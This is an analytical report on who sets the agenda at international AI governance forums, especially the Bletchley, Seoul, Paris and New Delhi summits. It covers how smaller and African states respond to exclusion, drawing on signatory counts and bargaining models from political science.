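# Who sets the agenda in international AI governance, and how smaller states respond to exclusion

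## The forums, and what it means to set an agenda

International AI governance consists of the meetings, agreements and organisations through which governments try to coordinate rules for artificial intelligence. No single body is in charge. Governments discuss AI at a series of summits held in different countries, in clubs with a fixed membership, in a network of public institutes that test AI models, at the United Nations, and more recently in two groupings that the United States and China lead. In most of these forums, a few governments have chosen the topics and decided whom to invite, usually governments of states that are home to the companies that build AI, or of those states' close allies. Other governments have had to work out how to respond.

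### The forums

Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, divides the forums into existing organisations that took up AI and new ones that deal only with AI. The distinction affects who can take part, because an existing organisation already has members and rules of procedure, while someone has to decide whom to invite to a new forum.

The best-known of the new forums are the AI summits. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023. Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) hosted the next three, and Geneva will follow in 2027. The host decides whom to invite, and each government chooses whether to sign the closing declaration. These declarations have no legal force, and neither do the promises that AI developers made at Seoul to adopt safety frameworks for their most capable models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025),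 a study of British AI policy, counts those promises as the Seoul summit's most significant result.

The G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) are older clubs. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its Hiroshima AI Process includes a voluntary reporting framework for AI developers, and governments outside the G7 can back the process as "Friends". In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI, which the G20 then endorsed (Global Network Initiative, *MAP AI Literature Review*). The G20 also includes China, India and Brazil. Neither the Hiroshima texts nor the OECD principles are binding. GPAI began in 2020 and is now part of the OECD. Under India's chairmanship in 2024, its members called for more low- and middle-income countries to join, and *The Annual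 AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, mentions Morocco as a newcomer.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a convention on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in 2024, and it binds the states that ratify it. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Most of the other entries in that survey are principles, declarations and strategies.

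In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The members run joint tests and compare methods, but nobody has to act on the results.

At the United Nations, all 193 member states have a seat by right. The UN has given governments non-binding advice on AI through a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, two General Assembly resolutions in 2024, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue), which met in Geneva in July 2026.

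The two newest groupings reflect the rivalry between the largest AI powers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed. The US State Department coordinates Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, whose non-binding declaration had 24 signatories by the end of June.

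Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues for spreading AI governance across many forums and calls attempts to consolidate it in one body premature. But with each extra forum, a small foreign ministry has to pay for another delegation and read another draft.

### Two faces of power

Agenda-setting means deciding which questions a forum takes up, how they are worded, and which are left out. The agenda setter is the state or group that chooses the themes and writes the first draft.

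The argument that setting an agenda is a form of power in its own right goes back to the American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. Robert Dahl had recently studied local politics in New Haven, Connecticut, by taking contested decisions and recording whose side won. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Bachrach and Baratz agreed that winning such contests is power, but objected that Dahl's method could detect only the disputes that reached a decision. They argued that people also exercise power when they keep a question from coming up, by shaping the values and procedures that make some subjects seem proper and others out of place. One of their illustrations is a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but then sits silent, so the minutes would record no conflict.

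The idea is hard to test because a question that nobody raised leaves no trace, and a researcher who looks for suppressed questions can probably find them anywhere. Bachrach and Baratz proposed reversing the order of study, so that researchers begin with the prevailing values and rules, work out whom these favour, and only then look at the formal decisions.

That advice suits AI forums well, because they seldom vote. Delegates bargain over a draft until nobody objects, or the host circulates a text and others sign or decline. A tally of votes would therefore show little, and the evidence has to come from drafts, guest lists and programmes. Items can also disappear from an agenda without a recorded dispute. The G7 updated the Hiroshima reporting framework in May 2026, but in June, as Tanner and colleagues note, the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. A meeting's name matters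 too, because a delegate has a harder time raising catastrophic risk at a meeting named for another subject. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that the "AI Safety Summit" of 2023 had become the "AI Action Summit" by 2025, and that Britain and the United States renamed their safety institutes.

Scholars differ on how far governments set the agenda. Natorski argues that states keep the decisive role in agenda-setting, negotiation and implementation, even though many companies and civil society groups take part in AI diplomacy. Chesterman stresses that a small number of private companies make many of the consequential choices about frontier AI (the most capable models of their time), such as what to build and when to release it. Natorski is mostly writing about the commitments that states negotiate with each other, while Chesterman is mostly writing about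 the technology itself, much of which those commitments do not cover. This distinction is getting harder to draw, however. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms joined the leaders for a working lunch on regulation and infrastructure. Few governments outside the G7 had comparable access.

### Degrees of exclusion

Exclusion here means being kept from agenda-setting, and it comes in degrees. A government may not be invited at all, as with Nigeria, which was not among the five partner countries that Tanner and colleagues list at Évian. Or it may be invited to only part of the process. The five partners (India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt) took part in the discussions, but it was the G7 leaders who adopted the summit's nine declarations.

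A government can also attend a forum, and even sign its declaration, without influencing the text. Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica in June 2026, six months after the first signatories had settled its declaration. A government can also participate fully in a meeting whose agenda omits its main concern. Military AI was not among the four themes of the UN Dialogue in July 2026, so a state mainly concerned about autonomous weapons had to raise the issue from outside the programme, as the Secretary-General did in his opening speech.

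An invitation fixes the Nigerian case but doesn't help the state worried about weapons. Outsiders can also spot a missing invitation more easily, because guest lists are public. To tell that a state's main concern is missing from the agenda, they have to know what that concern was. The UN has some unusually good evidence on this from the more than 1,500 written submissions it collected before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Capacity-building means help with the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use, test and govern AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. So when a forum's programme is all about safety, there is some reason to think that many governments would have written a different one.

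### Smaller states, large developing states and developer states

In this report, a smaller state is one that cannot shape AI rules alone because its population is small or its resources are few. Singapore qualifies because of its small population, despite its wealth, and Togo qualifies for both reasons. Large developing states such as India and Brazil are a separate category. They have poor regions and urgent development needs, but they also have big markets and diplomatic services, and they can host a summit or delay agreement on a text. Developer states are those whose companies or institutes build advanced AI models. The United States and China are far ahead of the others, with roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel on AI cited by Tanner and colleagues. Britain and France are developer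 states on a smaller scale. The categories can overlap, and India may well become a developer state too.

"Global South", the usual label for countries outside the rich world, and the newer "Global Majority" both group these together. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines the newer term as the countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been treated as racial minorities. The paper argues that the OECD, GPAI and EU frameworks have gained momentum without most of these countries. But it makes an exception for China, which has the computing power and expertise that the others lack, and singles out India for building significant capabilities. A statement about what "the Global South" wants from AI governance therefore covers China, which founded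 its own AI organisation; India, which hosted an AI summit; and dozens of states that have never received a draft in time to comment on it.

Finer groupings of countries do not follow the North–South line either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) puts Kenya, Nigeria and Peru in one group with Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The researchers chose the jurisdictions partly by which languages they could read, then checked the selection with a score that combined economic weight, defence, computing and mineral resources, diplomatic agility, democratic institutions and participation in international AI governance. Fourteen of the twenty belong to GPAI and sixteen are Friends of the Hiroshima process, so the group is on the whole well connected. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index)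 2025*, scored 40 countries and placed Singapore among the "All-round Leaders" with the United States and China. They placed India and South Africa among the "Foundation Seekers", which are weak on both AI development and governance instruments. This seems at odds with Okolo and Raji's picture of India as a rising challenger, but both descriptions are probably right, since India has a great deal of AI activity in total and much less relative to its size.

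### Who takes part in what

Two counts of participation come up again and again in arguments about exclusion. The better known comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body took seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 member states had endorsed each one or, in the case of the treaty, taken part in the drafting:

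- the OECD principles (2019)
- the G20 principles (2019)
- the Council of Europe's drafting group (2022–2024)
- a GPAI ministerial declaration (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

Seven countries were party to all seven initiatives, 44 to only one or two, and 118 to none. Those 118 were 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of the 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 countries in the group of Western states had joined at least one.

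The seven is close to an artefact of the sample, because one of the items was a G7 statement and no country outside the G7 could have been party to all seven. The 118 is more reliable, because several of the other items had many more parties. It still depends on the advisory body's decision to leave out regional agreements and the UN's own texts, including the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, on which all 118 countries had a say. The count also stops in the spring of 2024, before the Paris and New Delhi summits and the UN Dialogue. It is a fair description of the first five years of AI diplomacy. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher when it drafted the report, was still using the count in 2026 to argue that the most important AI documents have "hardly been 'global'".

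The other count comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which covers 40 countries. According to the World Internet Conference's summary, six countries have signed all five key international AI safety declarations. The six are the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore, France, South Korea and Japan. The five items are the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, two texts from a separate series of conferences on military AI, and attendance at the first meeting of the safety institute network, which is not a declaration, so "five safety declarations" is a generous description. As with the UN's seven, the format caps the count. The index places only eight of its 40 countries at that meeting, so no more than eight could have met all five criteria. If the index missed a signature by Canada or Australia, the other two, the count would rise to eight at most.

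The safety index covers few poorer countries, although Zeng and colleagues, who produced it, describe the 40 countries in their sister AGILE Index as a spread across income levels, regions and stages of technological development. South Africa is the only African country in the safety index, and there are no low-income countries, so most of the UN's 118 are missing. A sample that represented them would almost certainly give a smaller share than six in 40. The two counts also come from overlapping groups of critics, since Yi Zeng, who led the index, sat on the UN advisory body. He also co-led the World Internet Conference report, whose writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. That report's complaint that technologically leading countries dominate "standard-setting and agenda formation" is in line with Chinese diplomacy, although the UN figures support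 much of it.

Neither count measures exclusion directly, because a missing signature can have several causes. Sweden and Denmark have no tick for Bletchley in the index, but the European Union signed that declaration as a body. China has no tick for Seoul. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, it chose not to sign that declaration in 2024, then signed the one in Paris nine months later.

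## How hosts set the agenda of the AI summits

The host of an AI summit chooses the themes, draws up the guest list, appoints people to lead the preparatory groups and writes a draft declaration before governments sign the final version. The series has no permanent rules for any of this. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes summits that each host organises ad hoc, with no secretariat and no system for checking whether anyone kept the promises from the last one. A smaller state's chances of shaping the agenda therefore depend a good deal on who is hosting and how early the state learns of the host's plans.

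### From the choice of host to the final text

Hickok and colleagues found no transparent procedure for choosing hosts either. According to Computer Weekly, the British digital secretary Michelle Donelan named South Korea and then France as the next hosts in her opening remarks at Bletchley, before the delegates had discussed anything. A smaller state can offer to host, but there is no vote or application process to rely on.

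The host also decides whom to invite. Britain brought about 150 people to Bletchley. India, the first host to open its summit to the general public, recorded 600,000 participants, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). An invitation can bring more than a place at the meetings, since countries that attended Bletchley also got representatives on the panel advising on the scientific report on frontier AI that Britain commissioned there.

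The next step is to choose the themes and set up the groups that prepare them. For the New Delhi summit, India set up seven working groups and chaired all of them alongside foreign co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. Rwanda co-chaired the group on human capital. Smaller states can probably do most at this step, because the declaration's charters, platforms and guidelines built on the groups' recommendations, but a co-chair still works on a theme the host has picked.

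It is harder to find out who sees the draft declaration, and when. The best evidence comes from the EU, because the European Commission needs member states' consent before it endorses a text, and its requests are documented. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2023) shows that before Bletchley, member states approved the negotiation and the endorsement together in three days, finishing two days before the summit. Before Seoul, they discussed drafts on 8 May 2024 and had final versions on 13 May, eight days before the summit. According to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), the organisers had told the Commission only at a late stage that there would be documents to sign.

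France gave EU member states more time to discuss the summit statement. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists three meetings in January 2025 at which member states discussed drafts, followed by a final version on 4 February, six days before the Paris summit. For the New Delhi summit, member states received a revised draft on 10 February 2026, also six days ahead.

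These comments had some effect, since the Council's notes on both Seoul and Paris describe the final versions as revised in response to them. The Paris text changed again after that. In the version of 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but four days later they only took note of discussions in other forums. In New Delhi, by contrast, the adopted declaration matches the draft of 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), apart from small corrections of language, so ministers hoping to amend it at the summit were too late.

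These dates are all for EU members, including smaller states such as Malta and Estonia, which could comment on three drafts before Paris and had the Commission negotiating for them. The dates don't show when Senegal or Fiji received the same texts. A government outside such a bloc also has to do all its own reading and legal checking, possibly within a few days.

After that, a government can sign or decline, with few options in between. Italy approved the Paris text but reserved its position on joining the summit's main new initiative, a platform for public-interest AI, because too few details were available, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). If a G7 member lacked details four days before the launch, smaller governments probably knew even less. A government can also sign late, as New Zealand did when it joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after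 the summit.

### Bletchley and Seoul: a wide circle and a narrow one

Britain published five objectives for the Bletchley summit on 4 September 2023, two months before the delegates met. Four concerned the risks of frontier AI and ways of managing them, and the fifth was to showcase the good that safe AI could do. A week before the summit, it also published a discussion paper on frontier AI's capabilities and risks.

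Delegates did bring up other subjects. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that some ranked access to data and computing power among the most important needs. Others raised the position of developing countries that cannot build AI but will feel its effects. Equity is listed last of the summary's eight more ambitious ideas for later summits. Unlike the silent professor in Bachrach and Baratz's example, these delegates spoke up, but the objectives stayed as Britain had written them. Britain also wrote the summary, which openly includes British priorities alongside the points that participants raised.

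*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the twenty-eight countries and the EU that agreed to it. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states among them. The declaration supports policies that help developing countries build AI capacity, but its agenda for future work is to identify frontier risks and write policies to address them.

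On the second day a smaller group backed a more practical measure, testing new models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's members as ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), the EU, and ten AI companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The governments also planned to share results, when they could do so safely, with other countries where a model would be used. Brazil, India and the three African states had signed the declaration but were not part of this group. They could hope to receive test results, and perhaps help building their own testing capacity, on terms others had set.

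South Korea and Britain chaired the Seoul summit together in May 2024, and added innovation and inclusivity to safety as official priorities. The order of the meetings mattered because ministers from a wider group met only after leaders of the same ten countries and the EU had adopted a declaration on the three priorities. The leaders, who met online on the first day, also annexed a statement on the science of AI safety that aimed for an "international network among key partners", and the safety institute network followed in November. The ministers met the next day and said in their own statement, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), that they were "building upon" what the leaders had discussed.

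Twenty-seven countries and the EU backed the ministers' statement. Compared with Bletchley, the list added Mexico and New Zealand and lost Brazil, China and Ireland. The statement has a section on inclusivity that covers capacity-building and linguistic diversity, so the wider group of countries did get its subjects into a text. But fewer countries may have attended the session than backed the statement. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reported representatives from only 19 countries, along with executives from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

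### Paris

France widened the AI Action Summit's programme to five topics: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. India co-chaired the summit, and people from more than 100 countries attended. Fifty-seven countries, 27 of them EU members, signed the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and Britain did not. The French presidency's list has 58 entries because it includes Estonia twice. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories, including the EU and the African Union Commission.

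Wider access to AI was the first priority listed in the statement. Seven African states signed it, and it acknowledged the African Union's AI strategy. The nine founding members of the public-interest AI platform included Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, as well as Chile and Slovenia. Founding members presumably have more say in how an initiative develops than governments that only sign the statement announcing it.

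The discussion of safety shrank to a paragraph that commended the first two summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. In *Leaked*, a Transformer article about an earlier draft, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute complained that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems.

| Summit | Host's themes | Countries signing the main text | African signatories | Texts and initiatives of a smaller group |
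|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | 28 | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Testing statement: ten countries, the EU and AI companies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | 27 (ministers' statement) | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | Leaders' declaration and safety science statement: the same ten countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | 57 | Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa | Public-interest AI platform: nine founding countries |
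| New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven themes, including access to AI resources, skills and energy efficiency | 89 | Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania | Two voluntary commitments by AI companies |

### New Delhi

India was the first developing country to host an AI summit. It chose the motto "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", three guiding principles (people, planet and progress) and seven themes, called chakras. One theme was "democratising" AI resources, or making them cheaper and easier to get. The others were economic growth, security and trust, scientific research, social inclusion, skills, and AI systems that use less energy. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argued in a policy brief that the summit showed how to make those countries' concerns central to the global AI agenda.

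The declaration adopted at the AI Impact Summit (2026) partly supports this. It puts affordable access to AI resources first, and much of the rest covers skills, local innovation and research infrastructure. For most themes, the working groups produced something to go with the text, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of successful uses that other countries can copy. None of these products has a budget. Governments "take note of" or "recognize" them, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* called the commitments minimal and "operationally thin", and regretted that the summit had produced no new coalition of middle powers.

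This declaration drops several subjects that earlier ones covered. Two researchers from National Law University Delhi, writing in the Deccan Herald, pointed out that it omits human rights, which had featured in all the earlier declarations. It also omits linguistic diversity, which India has long championed and which both Seoul and Paris had included. The researchers listed gender and child safety as losses too, and they are right about gender, but neither the Seoul nor the Paris text mentions children. The words "safety" and "risk" are also absent. More surprisingly, so are "developing countries" and "capacity-building", which had both appeared in declarations at all three previous summits.

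In New Delhi, linguistic diversity came up in a separate set of voluntary commitments, in which AI companies promised to share evidence on how people use AI and to improve the testing of their models across languages and cultures. Governments had covered the subject themselves in Seoul and Paris.

#### How many signed

Published counts of the New Delhi Declaration's signatories range from 86 to 92, mainly because some count only countries and others include organisations. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported that the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, initially gave a figure of 86 countries and two international organisations. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations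 join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That total consists of 89 countries and the two organisations. The official list on an Indian embassy's website has 87 countries because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. The South Centre's figure of 92 countries in March may reflect another late signature, or it may count the organisations as countries.

Research ICT Africa said 75% of the signatories came from the Global South and 35% from the North, which adds up to 110%. The 75% figure must be too high, since the EU's 27 members alone make up 30% of the signatory countries.

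#### Why so few African states

Nalwoga, writing for the African digital policy organisation CIPESA, reported that only two African heads of state attended, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. She counted 11 African endorsements, but the official list has 12.

Twelve African states signed, four times as many as at Bletchley, and their share of the signatories rose slightly, from 11% to 13%. But those 12 are only 22% of Africa's 54 states, whereas about 55% of the UN's other members signed, including 12 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. This is a poor result for a summit that promised welfare for all.

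Nalwoga suggests that either the organisers consulted African governments too little or the agenda did not fit those governments' priorities. She also mentions tight budgets for attending international meetings and weak coordination at home. Alanoca and Okolo cite another explanation from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, who noted that the summit coincided with the start of Ramadan and with Lunar New Year.

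The summit's timing can explain some absences, but it is a weaker explanation for missing signatures. Egypt, Gambia, Morocco and Senegal, which all have Muslim majorities, signed, and three countries elsewhere joined after the summit ended. Money is a more plausible obstacle for the poorest governments, because an official has to read even a non-binding text and a minister has to approve it. But it can't be the main reason in every case. Gambia and Seychelles signed, while Nigeria and South Africa, with far larger foreign services, did not. Nigeria had signed at all three earlier summits. Togo sent a minister but isn't listed as a signatory.

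The New Delhi themes seem unlikely to have put off the African governments that did not sign, since most poorer governments ask for skills and affordable access. A poor fit with their priorities is a more convincing explanation when one considers that signing would have brought them no money and placed no obligation on anyone else. Paris had offered a little more, with an initiative to co-found and a mention of the African Union's strategy. The African Union Commission signed in Paris but is not on the New Delhi list. Poor consultation could also explain these facts, although Nalwoga gives no details of whom India consulted, and Rwanda's role in the working groups is some evidence against it.

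The lists also suggest that governments tend to sign when they already have close ties with the host, an explanation neither article offers. Djibouti and Monaco, both French-speaking, signed only in Paris. Of the eight African states that signed for the first time in New Delhi, four (Mauritius, Mozambique, Seychelles and Tanzania) are on the Indian Ocean. This is guesswork from a few cases, but if it is right, the African figure reflects India's diplomatic network at least as much as African opinion of the agenda.

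### How far a change of host changes the agenda

The themes changed from summit to summit. Some delegates raised access to computing power at Bletchley, and in New Delhi it was part of the first theme. Davison (2026), in *The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*, credits India with positioning low- and middle-income countries as agenda-setters. However, each summit had a different lead host and took place in a different year, so the host's effect is hard to separate from changes over time. Paris, which France and India co-chaired, had already put access first. Alanoca and Okolo see New Delhi largely as a continuation of Paris, with both summits moving away from governance and safety towards innovation and national AI champions.

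India's record suggests that hosts have less control over a summit's text than over its themes. India co-chaired the Paris summit and signed a statement there that included human rights language, but the declaration from its own summit a year later had none. Deccan Herald contributors attribute this to the search for a wide consensus. That is plausible, since China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States all signed, and a text acceptable to all of them is unlikely to contain demanding commitments.

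American influence is harder to establish. In Paris the US delegation had objected to references to environmental impact and to a role for the UN, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. The New Delhi declaration covers the environment mainly as a matter of energy efficiency and does not mention the UN, although the Paris statement had backed the UN Dialogue and the UN's new scientific panel. This time the United States signed, even though the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The draft of 10 February doesn't mention the UN either, so if India left out the UN to win the American signature, it had done so by then.

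Critics of the summits argue that companies kept their influence whoever was hosting. A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, wrote that hosts had consistently set aside the second day for closed talks between governments and industry. In New Delhi, civil society groups could not attend sessions at the main venue on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues describe the lasting image of the summit as Modi holding hands with mostly American technology executives. Investment pledges of about $200 billion (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*) also gave India a reason to please these executives.

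A photograph is evidence of access, but not of influence over a text. Several of these critics also speak for civil society organisations that wanted a larger role. Their complaint about being excluded is fair, but it doesn't show that smaller states lacked influence, because a government could have a delegate in a meeting that was closed to campaigners.

The wording of the declarations is better evidence of the companies' influence. AI Now had warned that India's theme of democratising AI might sidestep the concentration of computing power and data in a few companies and only widen access to their products. In Paris, governments had listed avoiding market concentration among their priorities. In New Delhi, they left that phrase out and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The companies' own commitments, to share usage data and test their models in more languages,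 would require little of them and might help them sell more. This doesn't prove that companies dictated the text, because India wants investment and its own AI industry and could have chosen the same wording without any lobbying.

There is fairly good evidence that hosts influence which subjects the summits cover, but only weak evidence that they influence the obligations placed on developers or large states. Even the change of subjects may not last. Hickok and colleagues doubt that the concerns of poorer countries will stay on the agenda as the series returns to Europe, and the next host is free to pick different themes.

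## A model of who accepts another state's agenda

Once a host has settled its text, an invited government that would have written a different one must decide whether to sign anyway. A model from the study of American school budgets gives a simple account of that decision, in which what people will accept depends on what they would be left with if they refused.

### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed referendums in which a school board or public agency proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. Because nobody else can propose a budget, voters who want something in the middle can't hold out for it. They have to compare the proposal with the fall-back, which is whatever happens after a no vote, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Economists had usually assumed that majority voting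 leads to the budget wanted by the median voter, the one in the middle of the range. That assumption is plausible when anyone can put forward a rival proposal.

Suppose a voter wants the town to spend $6 million on its schools, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If a no vote means $4 million, the voter accepts any budget up to $8 million. If a no vote means nothing for the schools, the voter accepts up to $12 million. A superintendent who wants the largest possible budget therefore does better when the fall-back, the result of a no vote, is worse for the voter. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) uses a compact version of this model, in which the fall-back is 0 and the responding party gains from any proposal below twice its ideal.

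Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that residents can, surprisingly, be better off when an agency may raise some money without asking them, because the agency can then no longer threaten to provide nothing if they reject its proposal. In one of their examples, three voters decide on a replacement for an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new one so expensive that all three would have preferred something cheaper.

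If voters reject a proposal in a referendum, the fall-back applies to everybody, but a government that refuses to sign an AI summit declaration does not stop the others from signing. Its outside option is therefore what it can obtain without taking part while the others go ahead.

### When others go ahead anyway

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber built a theory on this possibility, most fully in his book *Ruling the World* (2000). According to Cafruny's (2001) review of the book, Gruber was challenging the assumption, common to the main schools of international relations, that cooperation benefits every government that agrees to it. In *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation*, Gruber (1999) argues that this assumption overlooks "go-it-alone power", the ability of some states to set up an arrangement without the rest. The rest may then join voluntarily, even though they expect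 to end up worse off than if the arrangement had never existed, because they can no longer return to the old situation.

Gruber's best-known case is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994. Canada and the United States had made a bilateral trade agreement in the late 1980s, Mexico asked for one too, and the talks became trilateral. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments intensely disliked the arrangement but joined it, without being bullied, because they feared being left behind.

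Cameron's *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining* partly disputes this reading of NAFTA. It agrees that Canada was reluctant, since Canadian politicians expected neither large economic gains nor more influence from a three-way deal, but it describes Mexico as seeking economic benefits. This counts against Gruber less than it seems to, because a government can want the benefits of joining an agreement and still wish the agreement had never been made. Settling the question requires knowing whether Mexico would have preferred no Canada–US agreement, and its request for its own deal doesn't show that. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join such institutions but disagrees with his explanation of why the institutions have multiplied.

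Similar pressure can build even if no leading state intends it. Grewal's *Network Power* (2008) argues that people and countries choose to adopt common standards, but that this choice is not necessarily free, because a standard becomes harder to refuse as more others use it.

Romer and Rosenthal's setter cannot change the fall-back, because the law usually fixes it. Gruber (2009), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, gives the most weight to states that are least unhappy without an institution and states that can remove the status quo as an option. The latter can worsen the others' fall-back by going ahead without them. Whether anyone has this power in AI depends on the forum. A group that controls chips or early access to new models might have it, but the host of a summit that produces a non-binding declaration probably doesn't.

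### Exit, voice and loyalty

Romer and Rosenthal's voters can only accept or refuse. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) adds the option to complain. As he later summarised it in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, dissatisfied members can stay and voice their complaints, hoping to improve matters, or exit and take their business elsewhere. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps them from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives their complaints some time to take effect.

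Brookings' *Exit, voice, and loyalty* applies these terms to states. It describes the United States as loyal to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where it has always had a leading role, and as less consistently loyal to UN bodies where members have a more equal say. If that is right, loyalty may partly result from influence, and governments that have never had influence in a forum would have little loyalty to it.

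A complaint usually carries more weight when the member could leave, and some theorists have concluded that power comes only from being able to leave easily. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa disagrees, arguing that people who can't easily leave have more reason to organise and speak up. The members with the least influence may then be those who can leave with moderate difficulty, because enough of them leave to weaken the protest but too few to worry anyone. Schoppa's argument is more hopeful for smaller states with few alternatives, but it requires them to act together.

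### An illustration with two states

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A scale from 0 to 10 measures how far a joint AI programme favours access and capacity-building over frontier risk. A state signs a programme at point *x* if

|*x* − ideal| + *c* ≤ *r*

The first term is the distance between the programme and what the state wants. The second, *c*, is how much the state resents having been excluded from the drafting, and *r* is what it loses by staying out. A state with a good outside option has a low *r*. In a tie the state accepts the programme, as Romer and Rosenthal's voters accept a proposal. Putting resentment, wording and lost benefits on one scale is a strong assumption, but it makes the logic easy to follow.

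The setter's ideal is 2, a programme mostly about frontier risk. A smaller state and a developer state both have an ideal of 8. The smaller state would lose 6 points by staying out, perhaps because it relies on others for test results and training. The developer state can test models itself and would lose only 3 points.

If neither state minds being excluded, the smaller state signs at 2, even though that is 6 points from what it wants. The developer state refuses anything below 5. So the setter can keep its ideal programme and do without the developer, or move to 5 and give up 3 points. It moves only if the developer's signature is worth more than those 3 points. It could well be, since a safety agreement without an important developer covers fewer of the models it is meant to make safe.

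The smaller state would benefit from such a concession without having bargained for it, because a programme at 5 is only 3 points from its own ideal. But this benefit depends on the two states wanting the same thing. A developer state with an ideal of 0 would sign at 2, and the smaller state would gain nothing from the developer state's presence.

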